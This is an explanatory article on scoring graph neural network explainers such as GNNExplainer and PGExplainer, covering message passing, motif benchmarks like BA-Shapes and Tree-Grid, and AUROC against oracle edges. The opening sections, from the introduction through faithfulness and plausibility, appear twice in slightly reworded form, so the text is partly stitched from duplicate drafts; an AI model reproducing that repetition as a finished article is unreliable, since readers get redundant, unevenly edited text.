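# Scoring explanations of graph neural networks: AUROC against oracle edges and edge-removal fidelity curves

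## Graph neural networks, edge explanations and the two measures

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. A molecule is a graph of atoms joined by bonds, and a body of literature is a graph of documents joined by citations. A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph and numbers describing each node, and makes a prediction, such as whether a molecule causes mutations or which topic a document belongs to. Like other neural networks, a GNN does not give a reason for its prediction. An explainer is a method that tries to supply one. It takes a trained GNN and one of its predictions and returns an importance score for each edge.

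A set of edge scores can look convincing and still be wrong about the model, so researchers grade it, often with one of two common measures. Some benchmarks come with "oracle" edges, which their designers declare to be the correct explanation, and AUROC measures how well the scores separate those edges from the rest. Elsewhere, researchers delete edges in order of score and record how far the model's output falls.

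### Message passing

Most GNNs share a design that *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) distilled from at least eight earlier models. Each node starts with its list of input numbers as its representation. A layer of the network computes a message along every edge from the representation of the sending node. It then aggregates the messages arriving at each node, usually by adding them, and combines the result with the node's current representation to produce a new one. The next layer repeats this with the new representations.

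Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, write the layer in a form that makes the role of a single edge easy to see:

new h(v) = update( h(v), sum over neighbours u of c(u,v) × message(u,v) )

Here h(v) is the representation of node v, and c(u,v) is a coefficient that sets how much the message from u counts. Three widely used architectures differ in that coefficient:

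- The graph convolutional network (GCN), from Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, uses 1/√(d(u)·d(v)), where d is a node's number of edges plus one for a connection to itself, so messages to and from well-connected nodes count for less.
- The graph isomorphism network (GIN), from Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, gives every message a coefficient of one and takes the plain sum.
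- The graph attention network (GAT), from Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, learns a function that rates each neighbour, then rescales the ratings so that the coefficients at each node add up to one.

Suppose node v holds the number 1, its neighbours a, b and c hold 4, 6 and 8, and d is 4 for v, 4 for a, 9 for b and 16 for c. The example leaves out the learned weights. GIN adds the four numbers and gets 19. GCN multiplies the numbers from a, b and c by 1/4, 1/6 and 1/8 and v's own number by 1/4, then adds the results to get 3.25. A GAT that had learned to attend mostly to a might multiply a's number by 0.7 and the other three by 0.1 each, which gives 4.3. The edge from a supplies 21% of the total in GIN, 31% in GCN and 65% in GAT. How much an edge matters therefore depends on the trained model as well as the graph.

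Each layer moves information one step, so after L layers a node's representation depends on the part of the graph within L steps of it, called its computation graph. Suppose five nodes, numbered 1 to 5, are connected in a row, and a two-layer GNN classifies node 1. Of the other nodes, only 2 and 3 can send information to node 1, so an explainer that gives the edge 4–5 a high score for this prediction is wrong, whatever the model has learned. The edge 3–4 is a borderline case. No message that crosses it reaches node 1 within two layers, but in a GCN it still adds one to the number of edges at node 3, which changes the coefficient on the message from 3 to 2.

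In node classification, a classifier reads a single node's representation after the last layer and predicts that node's label. In graph classification, a "readout" step first combines the representations of all the nodes, for instance by summing them, and the classifier then labels the whole graph. A standard example is MUTAG, a set of 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. In node classification, each node has its own computation graph, so an edge can matter for one node's label and be irrelevant to another's. In graph classification, any edge in the graph could be important, and the important edges need not connect to each other.

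### What an explainer returns

The first general explainer for GNNs came from Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*. Their starting point is that the computation graph contains everything the GNN uses for a node, so a good explanation should be a small piece of it on which the GNN still makes the same prediction. Searching for that piece directly is hopeless, because a computation graph with 40 edges has about a trillion subgraphs. GNNExplainer replaces the yes-or-no choice about each edge with a soft mask, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the edge. The procedure is as follows:

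1. Freeze the trained GNN and give every edge in the computation graph an adjustable mask value.
2. Run the GNN on the masked graph and read off the probability it now gives to the class it originally predicted.
3. Compute a loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability plus a penalty on the sum of the mask values and another that pushes each value towards 0 or 1.
4. Adjust the mask by gradient descent to lower the loss, and repeat. The mask values at the end are the edge scores.

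The size penalty keeps the explanation from including every edge. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per edge, the prediction loss is the negative log probability of the predicted class, and the GNN gives that class a probability of 0.95 on all 40 edges. Keeping every edge gives a loss of 0.05 for the prediction plus 0.40 for size, or 0.45. Keeping six edges that preserve a probability of 0.93 gives 0.07 plus 0.06, or 0.13. Keeping a single edge that leaves a probability of only 0.40 gives 0.92 plus 0.01, or 0.93. The six-edge mask has the lowest total loss, but without the penalty the full graph would have the lowest because its prediction loss is smallest.

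Ying and colleagues derive the loss from mutual information, which measures how much knowing the subgraph reduces uncertainty about the prediction. The derivation replaces an average over random subgraphs with a single averaged mask, a step that assumes convexity, which neural networks do not have. They acknowledge this and justify the method by observing that it often finds good explanations in practice.

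GNNExplainer learns a new mask from scratch for each prediction. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) proposed PGExplainer, which trains one small neural network to produce masks for many predictions. For each edge, this network takes the GNN's final representations of the two endpoints. For node classification it also takes the representation of the node being explained, since the same edge can deserve different scores for different nodes. It outputs a score that sets the chance of keeping the edge, with 0 meaning an even chance and 2 meaning about 88%. During training, PGExplainer samples soft subgraphs according to these chances, runs the GNN on them, and adjusts the small network to make the GNN's outputs match its original ones across the whole training set. Like GNNExplainer, it also penalizes mask size and in-between values.

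After training, PGExplainer explains a new prediction in a single pass. Luo and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 108 times over GNNExplainer, though the comparison leaves out PGExplainer's training time. Because PGExplainer scores all edges with one shared network, two edges whose endpoints have the same representations must get the same score for a given prediction, even if only one of them matters.

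Other explainers use the gradient of the model's loss with respect to each edge, or average a GAT's attention coefficients over its layers. All of them give each edge a score, which can be used to rank the edges. Drawing the explanation requires choosing how many of the top-ranked edges to keep. In synthetic benchmarks, the designers plant a motif, a small fixed pattern such as a five-node house, in a larger graph. On these benchmarks, Luo and colleagues kept as many edges as the correct motif contains, which requires knowing the answer. AUROC and edge removal avoid this choice because they evaluate the ranking itself.

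Both explainers look for a subgraph that preserves the prediction, and more than one subgraph may do so. In *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran GNNExplainer twice on a GNN that had classified a film review as positive. The first run picked out the words "definitely win some hearts". The second picked out "win academy awards", from a clause predicting that the film would win none. On the Tree-Grid benchmark, they ran GNNExplainer five times and compared the six top-ranked edges. Two selections differed by 4.39 edge changes on average, compared with 1.38 for PGExplainer. A GNN with fixed weights computes its prediction the same way every time, so scores that change this much between runs cannot all describe that computation accurately.

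### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model uses, and plausible to the extent that it matches what people consider the right reason. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) calls for faithfulness, saying that a reliable explanation should highlight the nodes and edges the GNN relies on.

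## Graph neural networks, edge explanations and the two measures

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. A molecule is a graph of atoms joined by bonds, and a body of literature is a graph of documents joined by citations. A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph, along with numbers describing each node, and makes a prediction, such as whether a molecule causes mutations or which topic a document belongs to. Like other neural networks, a GNN does not explain its predictions. An explainer takes a trained GNN and one of its predictions, and tries to explain that prediction by giving each edge an importance score.

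A set of edge scores can look convincing and still be wrong about the model, so researchers commonly grade it in one of two ways. Some benchmarks come with "oracle" edges, which their designers declare to be the correct explanation, and AUROC measures how well the scores separate those edges from the rest. Where there are no oracle edges, researchers delete edges in order of score and record how far the model's output falls.

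### Message passing

Most GNNs share a design that *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) distilled from at least eight earlier models. Each node starts with a list of input numbers as its representation. A layer of the network computes a message along every edge from the representation of the node at the other end. It then aggregates the messages arriving at each node, usually by adding them up, and updates the node's representation by combining the aggregate with its current representation. The next layer repeats this with the new representations.

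Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, write the layer in a form that makes the role of a single edge easy to see. With a sum as the aggregation, it reads:

new h(v) = update( h(v), sum over neighbours u of c(u,v) × message(u,v) )

Here h(v) is the representation of node v, and c(u,v) is a coefficient that sets how much the message from u counts. Three widely used architectures differ in that coefficient:

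- The graph convolutional network (GCN), from Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, uses 1/√(d(u)·d(v)), where d is a node's number of edges plus one for a connection to itself, so messages to and from well-connected nodes count for less.
- The graph isomorphism network (GIN), from Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, gives every message a coefficient of one and takes the plain sum.
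- The graph attention network (GAT), from Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, learns a function that rates each neighbour, then rescales the ratings so that the coefficients at each node add up to one.

Suppose node v holds the number 1, its neighbours a, b and c hold 4, 6 and 8, and d is 4 for v, 4 for a, 9 for b and 16 for c. This example leaves out the learned weights. GIN adds the four numbers and gets 19. GCN multiplies the neighbours' numbers by 1/4, 1/6 and 1/8 and v's own by 1/4, which gives 3.25. A GAT that had learned to weight a heavily might use 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 for the neighbours and 0.1 for v, which gives 4.3. The edge from a supplies 21% of the total in GIN, 31% in GCN and 65% in GAT. How much an edge matters therefore depends on the trained model as well as the graph.

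Each layer moves information one step, so after L layers a node's representation depends on the part of the graph within L steps of it, called its computation graph. Take five nodes in a row, numbered 1 to 5, and a two-layer GNN that classifies node 1. Node 1 receives information from nodes 2 and 3 but not from 4 and 5. An explainer that gives the edge 4–5 a high score for this prediction is wrong, whatever the model has learned. The edge 3–4 is a borderline case. No message that crosses it reaches node 1 within two layers, but in a GCN the edge raises node 3's degree, which changes the coefficient on the message from 3 to 2.

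In node classification, a classifier predicts each node's label from that node's final representation. In graph classification, a "readout" step first combines all the nodes' final representations, for instance by summing them, and the classifier then predicts one label for the graph. MUTAG, a set of 4,337 molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium, is a standard example of graph classification. The task also affects which edges can appear in an explanation. In node classification, each node has its own computation graph, and an edge can matter for one node's label but not for another's. In graph classification, every edge is a candidate, and the important edges need not connect to each other.

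### What an explainer returns

The first general explainer for GNNs came from Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*. Their starting point is that the computation graph contains everything the GNN uses for a node, so a good explanation should be a small piece of it on which the GNN still makes the same prediction. Searching for that piece directly is hopeless, because a computation graph with 40 edges has about a trillion subgraphs. GNNExplainer replaces the yes-or-no choice about each edge with a soft mask, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the edge. The procedure is as follows:

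1. Freeze the trained GNN and give every edge in the computation graph an adjustable mask value.
2. Run the GNN on the masked graph and read off the probability it now gives to the class it originally predicted.
3. Compute a loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability plus a penalty on the sum of the mask values and another that pushes each value towards 0 or 1.
4. Adjust the mask by gradient descent to lower the loss, and repeat. The mask values at the end are the edge scores.

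The size penalty strongly affects which edges the explanation keeps. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per edge, the prediction loss is the negative log of the predicted class's probability, and the GNN gives that class a probability of 0.95 on all 40 edges. Keeping every edge gives a prediction loss of 0.05 and a size penalty of 0.40, for a total of 0.45. Keeping six edges that preserve a probability of 0.93 gives 0.07 plus 0.06, or 0.13. Keeping a single edge that leaves a probability of only 0.40 gives 0.93. The six-edge mask has the lowest total of the three, but without the penalty the full graph would have a lower loss, and the explanation would include every edge.

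Ying and colleagues derive the loss from mutual information, which measures how much knowing the subgraph reduces uncertainty about the prediction. The derivation replaces an average over random subgraphs with a single averaged mask, a step that assumes a convexity neural networks do not have. They acknowledge this and justify the method by observing that it often finds good explanations in practice.

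GNNExplainer starts from scratch for each prediction, whereas PGExplainer, proposed by Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, trains one small neural network to produce masks for many predictions. For each edge, this network takes the GNN's final representations of the two endpoints. For node classification, it also takes the representation of the node being explained, since the same edge can deserve different scores for different nodes. It outputs a score that sets the chance of keeping the edge, where 0 means a 50% chance and 2 means about 88%. During training, PGExplainer samples soft subgraphs according to these chances, runs the GNN on them, and adjusts the small network to bring the GNN's outputs close to its original ones across the training set. Penalties on size and in-between values apply here too.

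Once trained, PGExplainer explains a new prediction in a single pass. Luo and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 108 times over GNNExplainer, though the comparison leaves out PGExplainer's training time. A drawback of sharing one network is that, for a given prediction, two edges whose endpoints have the same representations must get the same score, even if only one of them matters.

Other explainers use the gradient of the model's loss with respect to each edge, or average a GAT's attention coefficients over its layers. All of them give each edge a score, and the scores rank the edges. Drawing the explanation requires choosing how many of the top-ranked edges to show. Synthetic benchmarks plant a motif, a small fixed pattern such as a five-node house, in a larger graph. On these benchmarks, Luo and colleagues kept as many edges as the correct motif contains, which requires knowing the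 answer. AUROC and edge removal evaluate the ranking itself, so they avoid this choice.

Both explainers look for a subgraph that preserves the prediction, and more than one subgraph may do so. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, ran GNNExplainer twice on one sentence from a positive film review. The first run selected "definitely win some hearts". The second selected "win academy awards", from a clause predicting that the film would win none. They also ran each explainer five times on the Tree-Grid benchmark and compared the six top-ranked edges from each run, counting the edges on which two selections differed. The average was 4.39 for GNNExplainer and 1.38 for PGExplainer. A GNN with fixed weights computes its prediction the same way every time, so scores that change this much between runs are at best partial descriptions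 of that computation.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model uses, and plausibility is how well it matches what people consider the right reason. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) judges explanations by faithfulness, and counts one as reliable if it highlights the key features of nodes and edges that the GNN relies on. In *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022) score plausibility as AUROC against the pattern an accurate GNN should have learned. They score faithfulness, which they call fidelity, by comparing the GNN's output on the full graph with its output on the explanation alone or on the graph with the explanation removed.

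*BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, uses plausibility to evaluate the GNN itself. If the explanations describe the model well, their distance from human reasons shows how far the model's reasoning is from ours. This interpretation requires establishing faithfulness separately. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) still separates the two, treating AUROC against a planted pattern as plausibility and faithfulness as a matter settled by its model's design.

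Zhao and colleagues built a dataset, MixMotif, on which an explanation can have one of the two properties without the other. Each graph joins a base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel) to a motif (a cycle, a house or a grid), and the label is the type of motif. In the clean version, each motif is equally likely to be joined to any base. In the mixed version, particular motifs tend to go with particular bases, so a GNN can use the base instead of the motif to predict the label. They trained one GNN on each version and scored explainers by AUROC against the motif edges, where 1 means that every motif edge ranks above every other edge and 0.5 is chance. They tested the original PGExplainer and a modified form, which also requires the GNN's internal representations of the explanation to stay close to those of the original graph.

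| | GNN trained on clean data | GNN trained on mixed data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean test graphs | 0.982 | 0.765 |
| Accuracy on mixed test graphs | 0.978 | 0.994 |
| AUROC against the motif, PGExplainer | 0.711 | 0.748 |
| AUROC against the motif, modified PGExplainer | 0.795 | 0.266 |

The second GNN loses more than 20 points of accuracy when the base stops being informative, so it had learned to rely on the base. PGExplainer still marks the motif, slightly more strongly than before. Its explanations of this GNN are plausible, because the motif does define the label, but they don't show that the GNN relies on the base.

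The modified version's output changes when the model changes, as it should, but its score of 0.266 is hard to interpret. The GNN reaches 0.765 accuracy on clean graphs, where the base carries no information and guessing among three labels would be right about a third of the time, so it must still be using the motif to some degree. The correct edge ranking for this model is unknown, and an explainer could also ignore the motif too much.

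### The two-part protocol

In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues evaluate faithfulness in two ways. Where oracle explanations exist, they compute AUROC on the edge scores, reasoning that the "well-trained target GNN should follow those predefined explanations". They did this for a three-layer GCN on four datasets, including MUTAG. Where no oracle exists, they remove edges one at a time, starting with the highest score, and measure how the predictions change. A faster drop in performance counts as stronger fidelity.

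The first part uses a measure of plausibility as a measure of faithfulness, which depends on the quoted assumption. The argument is that the motif determines the label and the GNN predicts the label accurately, so the GNN must be using the motif, and an explainer that finds the motif has found what the GNN uses. The weak step is inferring from the GNN's accuracy that it uses the motif. The biased GNN on MixMotif was 99.4% accurate on graphs like those it had trained on, yet it had learned to rely on the base.

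It is also unclear how well trained the GNN has to be. Longa and colleagues discard any model with a training accuracy below 0.95 and score explanations only for cases the model gets right. The GNNs that Luo and colleagues explained reached a test accuracy of 0.97 on BA-Shapes, a benchmark with planted houses, but only 0.87 on MUTAG. An accuracy threshold screens out models that have learned too little, but it doesn't exclude a model that is accurate because it learned a shortcut.

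The second measure needs no oracle edges. It plots classification accuracy against the number of edges removed, which tests whether the top-ranked edges are necessary to the prediction. The literature usually reports this property as Fid+. Its counterpart, Fid-, keeps only the explanation and tests whether that is sufficient. Zhao and colleagues used edge removal on Graph-SST5, a set of sentences in which words are nodes and grammatical dependencies are edges, with no correct edges marked. They also used it on Tree-Grid, which has oracle edges, so both measures apply there.

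Edge removal also assumes that the GNN's behaviour on a damaged graph reflects how it handled the intact one. In the same paper, Zhao and colleagues point out that removing bonds from a molecule can produce an invalid molecule unlike anything in the training data, and that the model's predictions on such molecules are less reliable. They raise this point against explainers that search for subgraphs by masking the input, but it also applies to the removal curve, which feeds the GNN the same kind of graph.

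## How planted motifs supply oracle edges

AUROC compares edge scores with a list of correct edges, but most real graphs have no such list. Researchers therefore build synthetic graphs in which the correct edges are known. They generate a base graph, attach copies of a motif to it, and assign labels according to the motifs. The motif edges serve as the oracle edges. Ying and colleagues built four node-classification benchmarks this way to test GNNExplainer, including BA-Shapes and Tree-Grid.

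### BA-Shapes

BA-Shapes is a single graph. The steps to build it are:

1. Grow a Barabási–Albert graph (the "BA" in the name) of 300 nodes. Nodes join one at a time, and each newcomer connects to a fixed number of existing nodes, favouring those that already have many edges, so a few nodes become hubs. The version in PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library for GNNs, gives each newcomer five edges.
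2. Make 80 houses. A house has five nodes and six edges. Four edges form a square, and two connect the square's upper corners to a roof node.
3. Connect each house to a randomly selected base node.
4. Add 0.1N random edges as noise, where N is the number of nodes.
5. Label every node by its role: base graph, or top, middle or bottom of a house.

The graph has 300 + 80 × 5 = 700 nodes, of which 300 belong to the base, 80 are tops, 160 are middles and 160 are bottoms.

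The base graph has (300 − 5) × 5 = 1,475 edges, the houses have 480, and 80 more connect the houses to the base, which makes 2,035 before the random edges. Luo and colleagues report 4,110, about twice as many, because GNN software stores an undirected edge as two directed ones, one for each direction a message can travel. Debian's *ba_shapes.py*, a copy of PyTorch Geometric's older code for this benchmark, lists the 6 edges of a house as 12 entries. Halving the published count gives 2,055 edges, of which the 480 oracle edges make up 23%.

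That total allows only 20 random edges, or 1% of 2,035, whereas 0.1N would be 70. Luo and colleagues' graph therefore probably had much less noise than the written recipe would produce.

### Tree-Grid

Tree-Grid replaces the base graph with a balanced binary tree, in which every node except those at the bottom has two children. With eight levels below the root, the tree has 2⁹ − 1 = 511 nodes and 510 edges. The motif is a 3-by-3 grid with nine nodes and 12 edges. The graph contains 80 of these grids, for a total of 511 + 80 × 9 = 1,231 nodes. The two classes are tree nodes and grid nodes, and a model that always predicted "grid" would be right 58% of the time.

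The tree, the grids and the 80 connecting edges add up to 510 + 960 + 80 = 1,550 edges. The published count of 3,410 again includes both directions, so the graph has 1,705 undirected edges. That is 155 more than the sum, which is exactly 10% of 1,550, whereas 0.1N would be 123. The oracle edges are 960 of the 1,705, or 56%, more than twice the share in BA-Shapes.

These shares describe the whole graph, but an explainer for node classification ranks only the edges in one node's computation graph. Suppose a three-layer GNN classifies a corner node of a grid, and an edge connects that node to one in the middle of the tree. Ignoring random edges, the GNN can use 10 grid edges, the connecting edge and 9 tree edges, so half are oracle edges. The other two grid edges, at the opposite corner, are too far away for their messages to reach the node in three layers. For the node at the centre of the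 same grid, the GNN can use all 12 grid edges and the connecting edge, so 92% are oracle edges. In BA-Shapes, a base node has about ten edges on average, so the computation graph of a house node next to the base contains six oracle edges and roughly a hundred others.

### The other early benchmarks

The table gives the node and edge counts that Luo and colleagues published, with the edge counts halved so that each edge is counted once. The oracle columns are calculated from the number and size of the motifs.

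| Benchmark | Motifs | Nodes | Edges | Oracle edges | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 80 houses | 700 | 2,055 | 480 | 23% |
| BA-Community | 160 houses | 1,400 | 4,460 | 960 | 22% |
| Tree-Cycles | 60 six-node cycles | 871 | 975 | 360 | 37% |
| Tree-Grid | 80 grids | 1,231 | 1,705 | 960 | 56% |
| BA-2Motifs | 500 houses, 500 five-node cycles | 25,000 | 25,696 | 5,500 | 21% |

BA-Community joins two BA-Shapes graphs and has eight classes, one for each combination of role and community. Input features follow a different normal distribution in each community. The house edges can therefore explain a node's role, but the features indicate its community, and an edge ranking does not score features.

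Tree-Cycles attaches six-node cycles to the same 511-node tree as Tree-Grid. Ying et al. and Luo et al. both report 80 cycles, which would make 511 + 80 × 6 = 991 nodes. The published total is 871 nodes, which matches 60 cycles.

Luo and colleagues added BA-2Motifs for graph classification. Each graph is a small Barabási–Albert graph with either a house or a five-node cycle attached, and the label is the type of motif. They report 800 graphs in their text and 1,000 in their table of statistics. The table is probably right, because 25,000 nodes across 1,000 graphs is exactly 25 per graph. The dataset that PyTorch Geometric distributes, described in Debian's *ba2motif_dataset.py*, also has 1,000.

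Infection takes a different approach, with a path as the oracle instead of a fixed shape. It comes from Faber and colleagues (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. Longa and colleagues build it from a random directed graph of 1,000 nodes in which any node links to any other with probability 0.004, so each node receives about four edges. They mark 50 random nodes as infected, and the label of every node depends on the length of the shortest directed path to it from an infected node. The original has five classes, for distances of 0, 1, 2, 3, and 4 or more. Longa and colleagues merge them into three and give each its own oracle:

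- If the node is itself infected, the explanation is the node.
- If the distance is 1 or 2, the explanation is any directed path of that length from an infected node.
- If the distance is 3 or more, the explanation is every path of up to two steps that leads to the node, since the GNN has to check all of them to rule out an infection.

In the last case, the oracle is the entire computation graph of the two-layer GNN, so that graph contains no wrong edge for an explainer to pick. In the middle case, a node may have several equally short paths. Longa and colleagues score the explanation against each valid path and keep the best result. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) avoids the ambiguity in its Infection experiments by testing only nodes with a single infection path.

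### Mutagenic molecules

For the 4,337 real molecules labelled for mutagenicity, the oracle edges come from chemistry rather than planted motifs. Ying and colleagues, citing earlier work, treated carbon rings and the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂ as known causes of mutation. Luo and colleagues noticed that carbon rings are common in both classes and therefore do not distinguish them, so they treated the rings as the base graph and only NH₂ and NO₂ as motifs.

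Because of that decision, Luo and colleagues presented a carbon ring in GNNExplainer's output as an error, whereas Ying and colleagues had presented one as a correct finding. The revised oracle is also very small. Molecules in this set average about 31 bonds, and an NO₂ group contains two, so one group's oracle edges make up about 6% of the bonds. Luo and colleagues score only the mutagenic molecules, since the others have no agreed motif.

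*Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) kept only the 1,768 of 4,337 molecules whose labels match the presence or absence of five chemical groups, including NH₂ and NO₂. For the other 59%, the five groups predict the wrong label, so an accurate GNN must use other features.

The dataset's name also causes confusion. Ying and colleagues call it MUTAG in their paper, but their code repository lists it as Mutagenicity. Di Mauro and colleagues use the two names for different datasets. Their Mutagenicity comes from a 2005 study of chemical groups that predict mutagenicity, and their MUTAG from a 1991 study of nitro compounds. All nitro compounds contain NO₂, so its presence cannot separate the classes in the 1991 set. A score "on MUTAG" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the number of molecules.

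### Why the motif counts as the right answer

The case for oracle edges is that an accurate GNN must be using the motif, since the labels depend on it. In BA-Shapes, a node is labeled "top" only because of its position in a house, and the process that generated the base graph did not depend on the labels. The nodes have no informative features, so a GNN can predict labels only from the connections.

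This is a good argument that the house matters, but the oracle marks all six house edges as important and every other edge as unimportant, which the label rule does not establish. Nearly every base node has at least five edges, while a house node usually has two to four, so a GNN could learn a lot from the number of edges at each node.

The argument is weaker for MUTAG, where the label comes from a measurement, and stronger for datasets of real molecules where a rule defines the label. Agarwal and colleagues include one such dataset, Benzene, with 12,000 molecules labeled by whether they contain a benzene ring. The ring is then the right explanation of the label by definition, as a house is in BA-Shapes. If a molecule has several benzene rings, each one is a valid explanation.

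### Choices the recipe leaves open

After planting a motif, a benchmark designer must still choose which edges to mark, including whether to mark the edge that joins the motif to the base. Luo and colleagues and PyTorch Geometric's generator mark only edges inside motifs, so the connecting edge counts as a wrong answer. That is reasonable if the question is what makes a node the top of a house. But the connecting edge also carries messages between the house and the base, and in a GCN it changes the weights on other messages.

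Random edges raise a similar question when they join two nodes of the same motif, because such an edge is inside the motif but was not part of its design. In BA-Shapes, the chance that any of the 20 random edges does this is about 3%. In Tree-Grid, which has 155 random edges and larger motifs, it is about one in three. In both graphs, about four in five random edges touch a motif at one end. These edges bring outside messages into the motif, and the oracle marks them as irrelevant.

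A node's computation graph may also contain a house motif other than its own. Zhao and colleagues define the oracle for a house node as the edges inside its own house. Luo and colleagues describe the positive edges as those inside motifs, without saying whether a neighbouring house counts. An explainer that highlights a neighbouring house is therefore wrong under the first definition, but right if all motif edges count as positive.

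In BA-Shapes, 300 of the 700 nodes are in no motif, so they have no motif to serve as the oracle. Longa and colleagues take a house as the expected explanation for all four classes, including base nodes, whose label means that they are not in one. Zhao and colleagues define the oracle only for nodes in motifs. In BA-2Motifs, both classes have a motif, but a GNN can still learn to look for only one of the motifs and predict the other class by default, as *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) explains in summarizing Faber and colleagues.

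Researchers also have to decide how accurate the GNN must be before its explanations are worth grading. Ying and colleagues report accuracies of at least 95% for node classification and 85% for graph classification. The GNN that Luo and colleagues trained on Tree-Grid reached only 92% on training nodes and 94% on test nodes. On three of Longa and colleagues' four graph-classification datasets, GAT and GraphSAGE missed the required training accuracy of 95%, but the results table still includes a model with 92%. Di Mauro and colleagues exclude only models that barely beat chance, such as classifiers for a toxicity dataset with a balanced accuracy of about 0.55, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

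### GraphXAI's generator

Agarwal and colleagues tried to fix several of these problems with ShapeGGen, a generator in their GraphXAI software library. It produces graphs for node classification, and its settings control properties such as the motif, the size of the graph and how informative the node features are. It works as follows:

1. Make many copies of a motif and attach a random number of extra nodes to each. In the standard version, SG-Base, there are 1,200 houses with an average of six extra nodes each.
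2. Connect some of the resulting pieces to each other. Reject any edge that would put more than K motifs next to the same node, where K is the number of classes, and keep the largest connected part of the graph. SG-Base ends up with more than 10,000 nodes.
3. Count the motifs that contain at least one of a node's direct neighbours, and subtract one to get the node's label. With two classes, a node next to one house gets the label 0 and a node next to two houses gets the label 1.
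4. Give each node a list of features, some of which correlate with its label. SG-Base has 11 features, of which four are informative.
5. Take the node's computation graph and mark an edge as an oracle edge if each of its ends is either in a motif or is the node itself.

Here every node has at least one motif next to it, so no class lacks an explanation. The rule in step 5 also determines whether to mark a connecting edge. If a node outside any house has edges to two houses, those edges give it the label 1, and the rule marks them. However, Agarwal and colleagues' pseudocode marks an edge only if both of its ends are in motifs, so it leaves those two edges out.

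A label depends on motifs next to the node, but step 5 marks the edges of every motif in the computation graph, which reaches three steps out in SG-Base. A house two or three steps away can therefore supply oracle edges without affecting the label. A GNN can also predict the label from the informative features, without using the motifs.

The generator's main advantage is that researchers can vary a property and see how explainers respond. Agarwal and colleagues compared graphs containing triangles with graphs containing houses. They measured unfaithfulness, which is how much the GNN's output changes when it is given only the top-ranked part of the graph. Unfaithfulness was about 60% lower on the triangle graphs, and they concluded that explainers do worse on larger motifs. But the two settings also differ slightly in the average size of each piece and in how clearly the features separate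 the classes, so the motif may not account for all of the gap.

### Benchmarks in current use

Newer datasets often plant motifs in ways that block a particular shortcut or require the GNN to combine evidence. Longa and colleagues built four such datasets for graph classification. In Grid, half of the 1,000 graphs contain a 3-by-3 grid. The base graphs in that half are smaller, so both classes have the same average number of nodes and size alone reveals less about the label. Grid-House labels a graph positive only if it contains both a grid and a house. In Stars, the label depends on how many star shapes the graph contains, and in House-Color, it depends on whether one house is entirely blue or entirely green.

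In BA-MultiShapes, a set of 1,000 graphs that PyTorch Geometric distributes, the planted motifs are houses, wheels and grids. A graph is positive if it contains exactly two of the three. A graph with all three is therefore negative, and it is not obvious which edges should explain that label.

Tortorella (2025) still describes evaluation as typically starting by choosing or generating datasets that have ground-truth explanations. *GInX-Eval* (2023) used five datasets with oracle explanations, including BA-2Motifs, MUTAG and Benzene. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* tests on Infection and on Negative Evidence, a task in which some edges count against a class. It points out that GNNExplainer scores those edges zero, the same as irrelevant ones. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) argues that artificial graphs and simplified tasks miss the complexity of real problems, and offers real molecules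 with known reasons for their labels.

Di Mauro and colleagues used four synthetic graph-classification datasets with oracle edges: BA-2Motifs, BA-MultiShapes, SPMotif and Synth-Dist, which they designed themselves. SPMotif combines a motif that determines the label with a base from one of three families, and they generate it so that the base gives no information about the label. Every Synth-Dist graph contains two identical houses, and the label is whether the distance between them is above or below a threshold, so counting houses doesn't help predict it. The oracle includes both houses and the shortest path between them, because the label depends on that path. Average GIN accuracy on Synth-Dist rises from 62% with two layers to 100% with five, as the network becomes deep enough to relate the two houses.

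## How AUROC is computed on edge scores

Ying and colleagues turned the comparison with oracle edges into a classification problem. Oracle edges are the positive examples, all other edges are the negative ones, and the explainer's score for an edge serves as the prediction. Luo and colleagues kept this set-up and measured the result with AUROC. For one prediction of the GNN, the calculation has five steps:

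1. List the candidate edges. For node classification, these are usually the edges in the node's computation graph. For graph classification, they are all the edges in the graph.
2. Label each candidate as an oracle edge or not.
3. Run the explainer to get a score for each candidate.
4. Pair every oracle edge with every other edge. A pair earns 1 if the oracle edge has the higher score, 0.5 if the scores are equal, and 0 otherwise.
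5. Add up the points and divide by the number of pairs.

With P oracle edges and N other edges, this gives:

AUROC = (pairs in which the oracle edge has the higher score + 0.5 × tied pairs) / (P × N)

AUROC is 1 if all oracle edges rank above all other edges, 0 if they all rank below, and about 0.5 if the scores are random.

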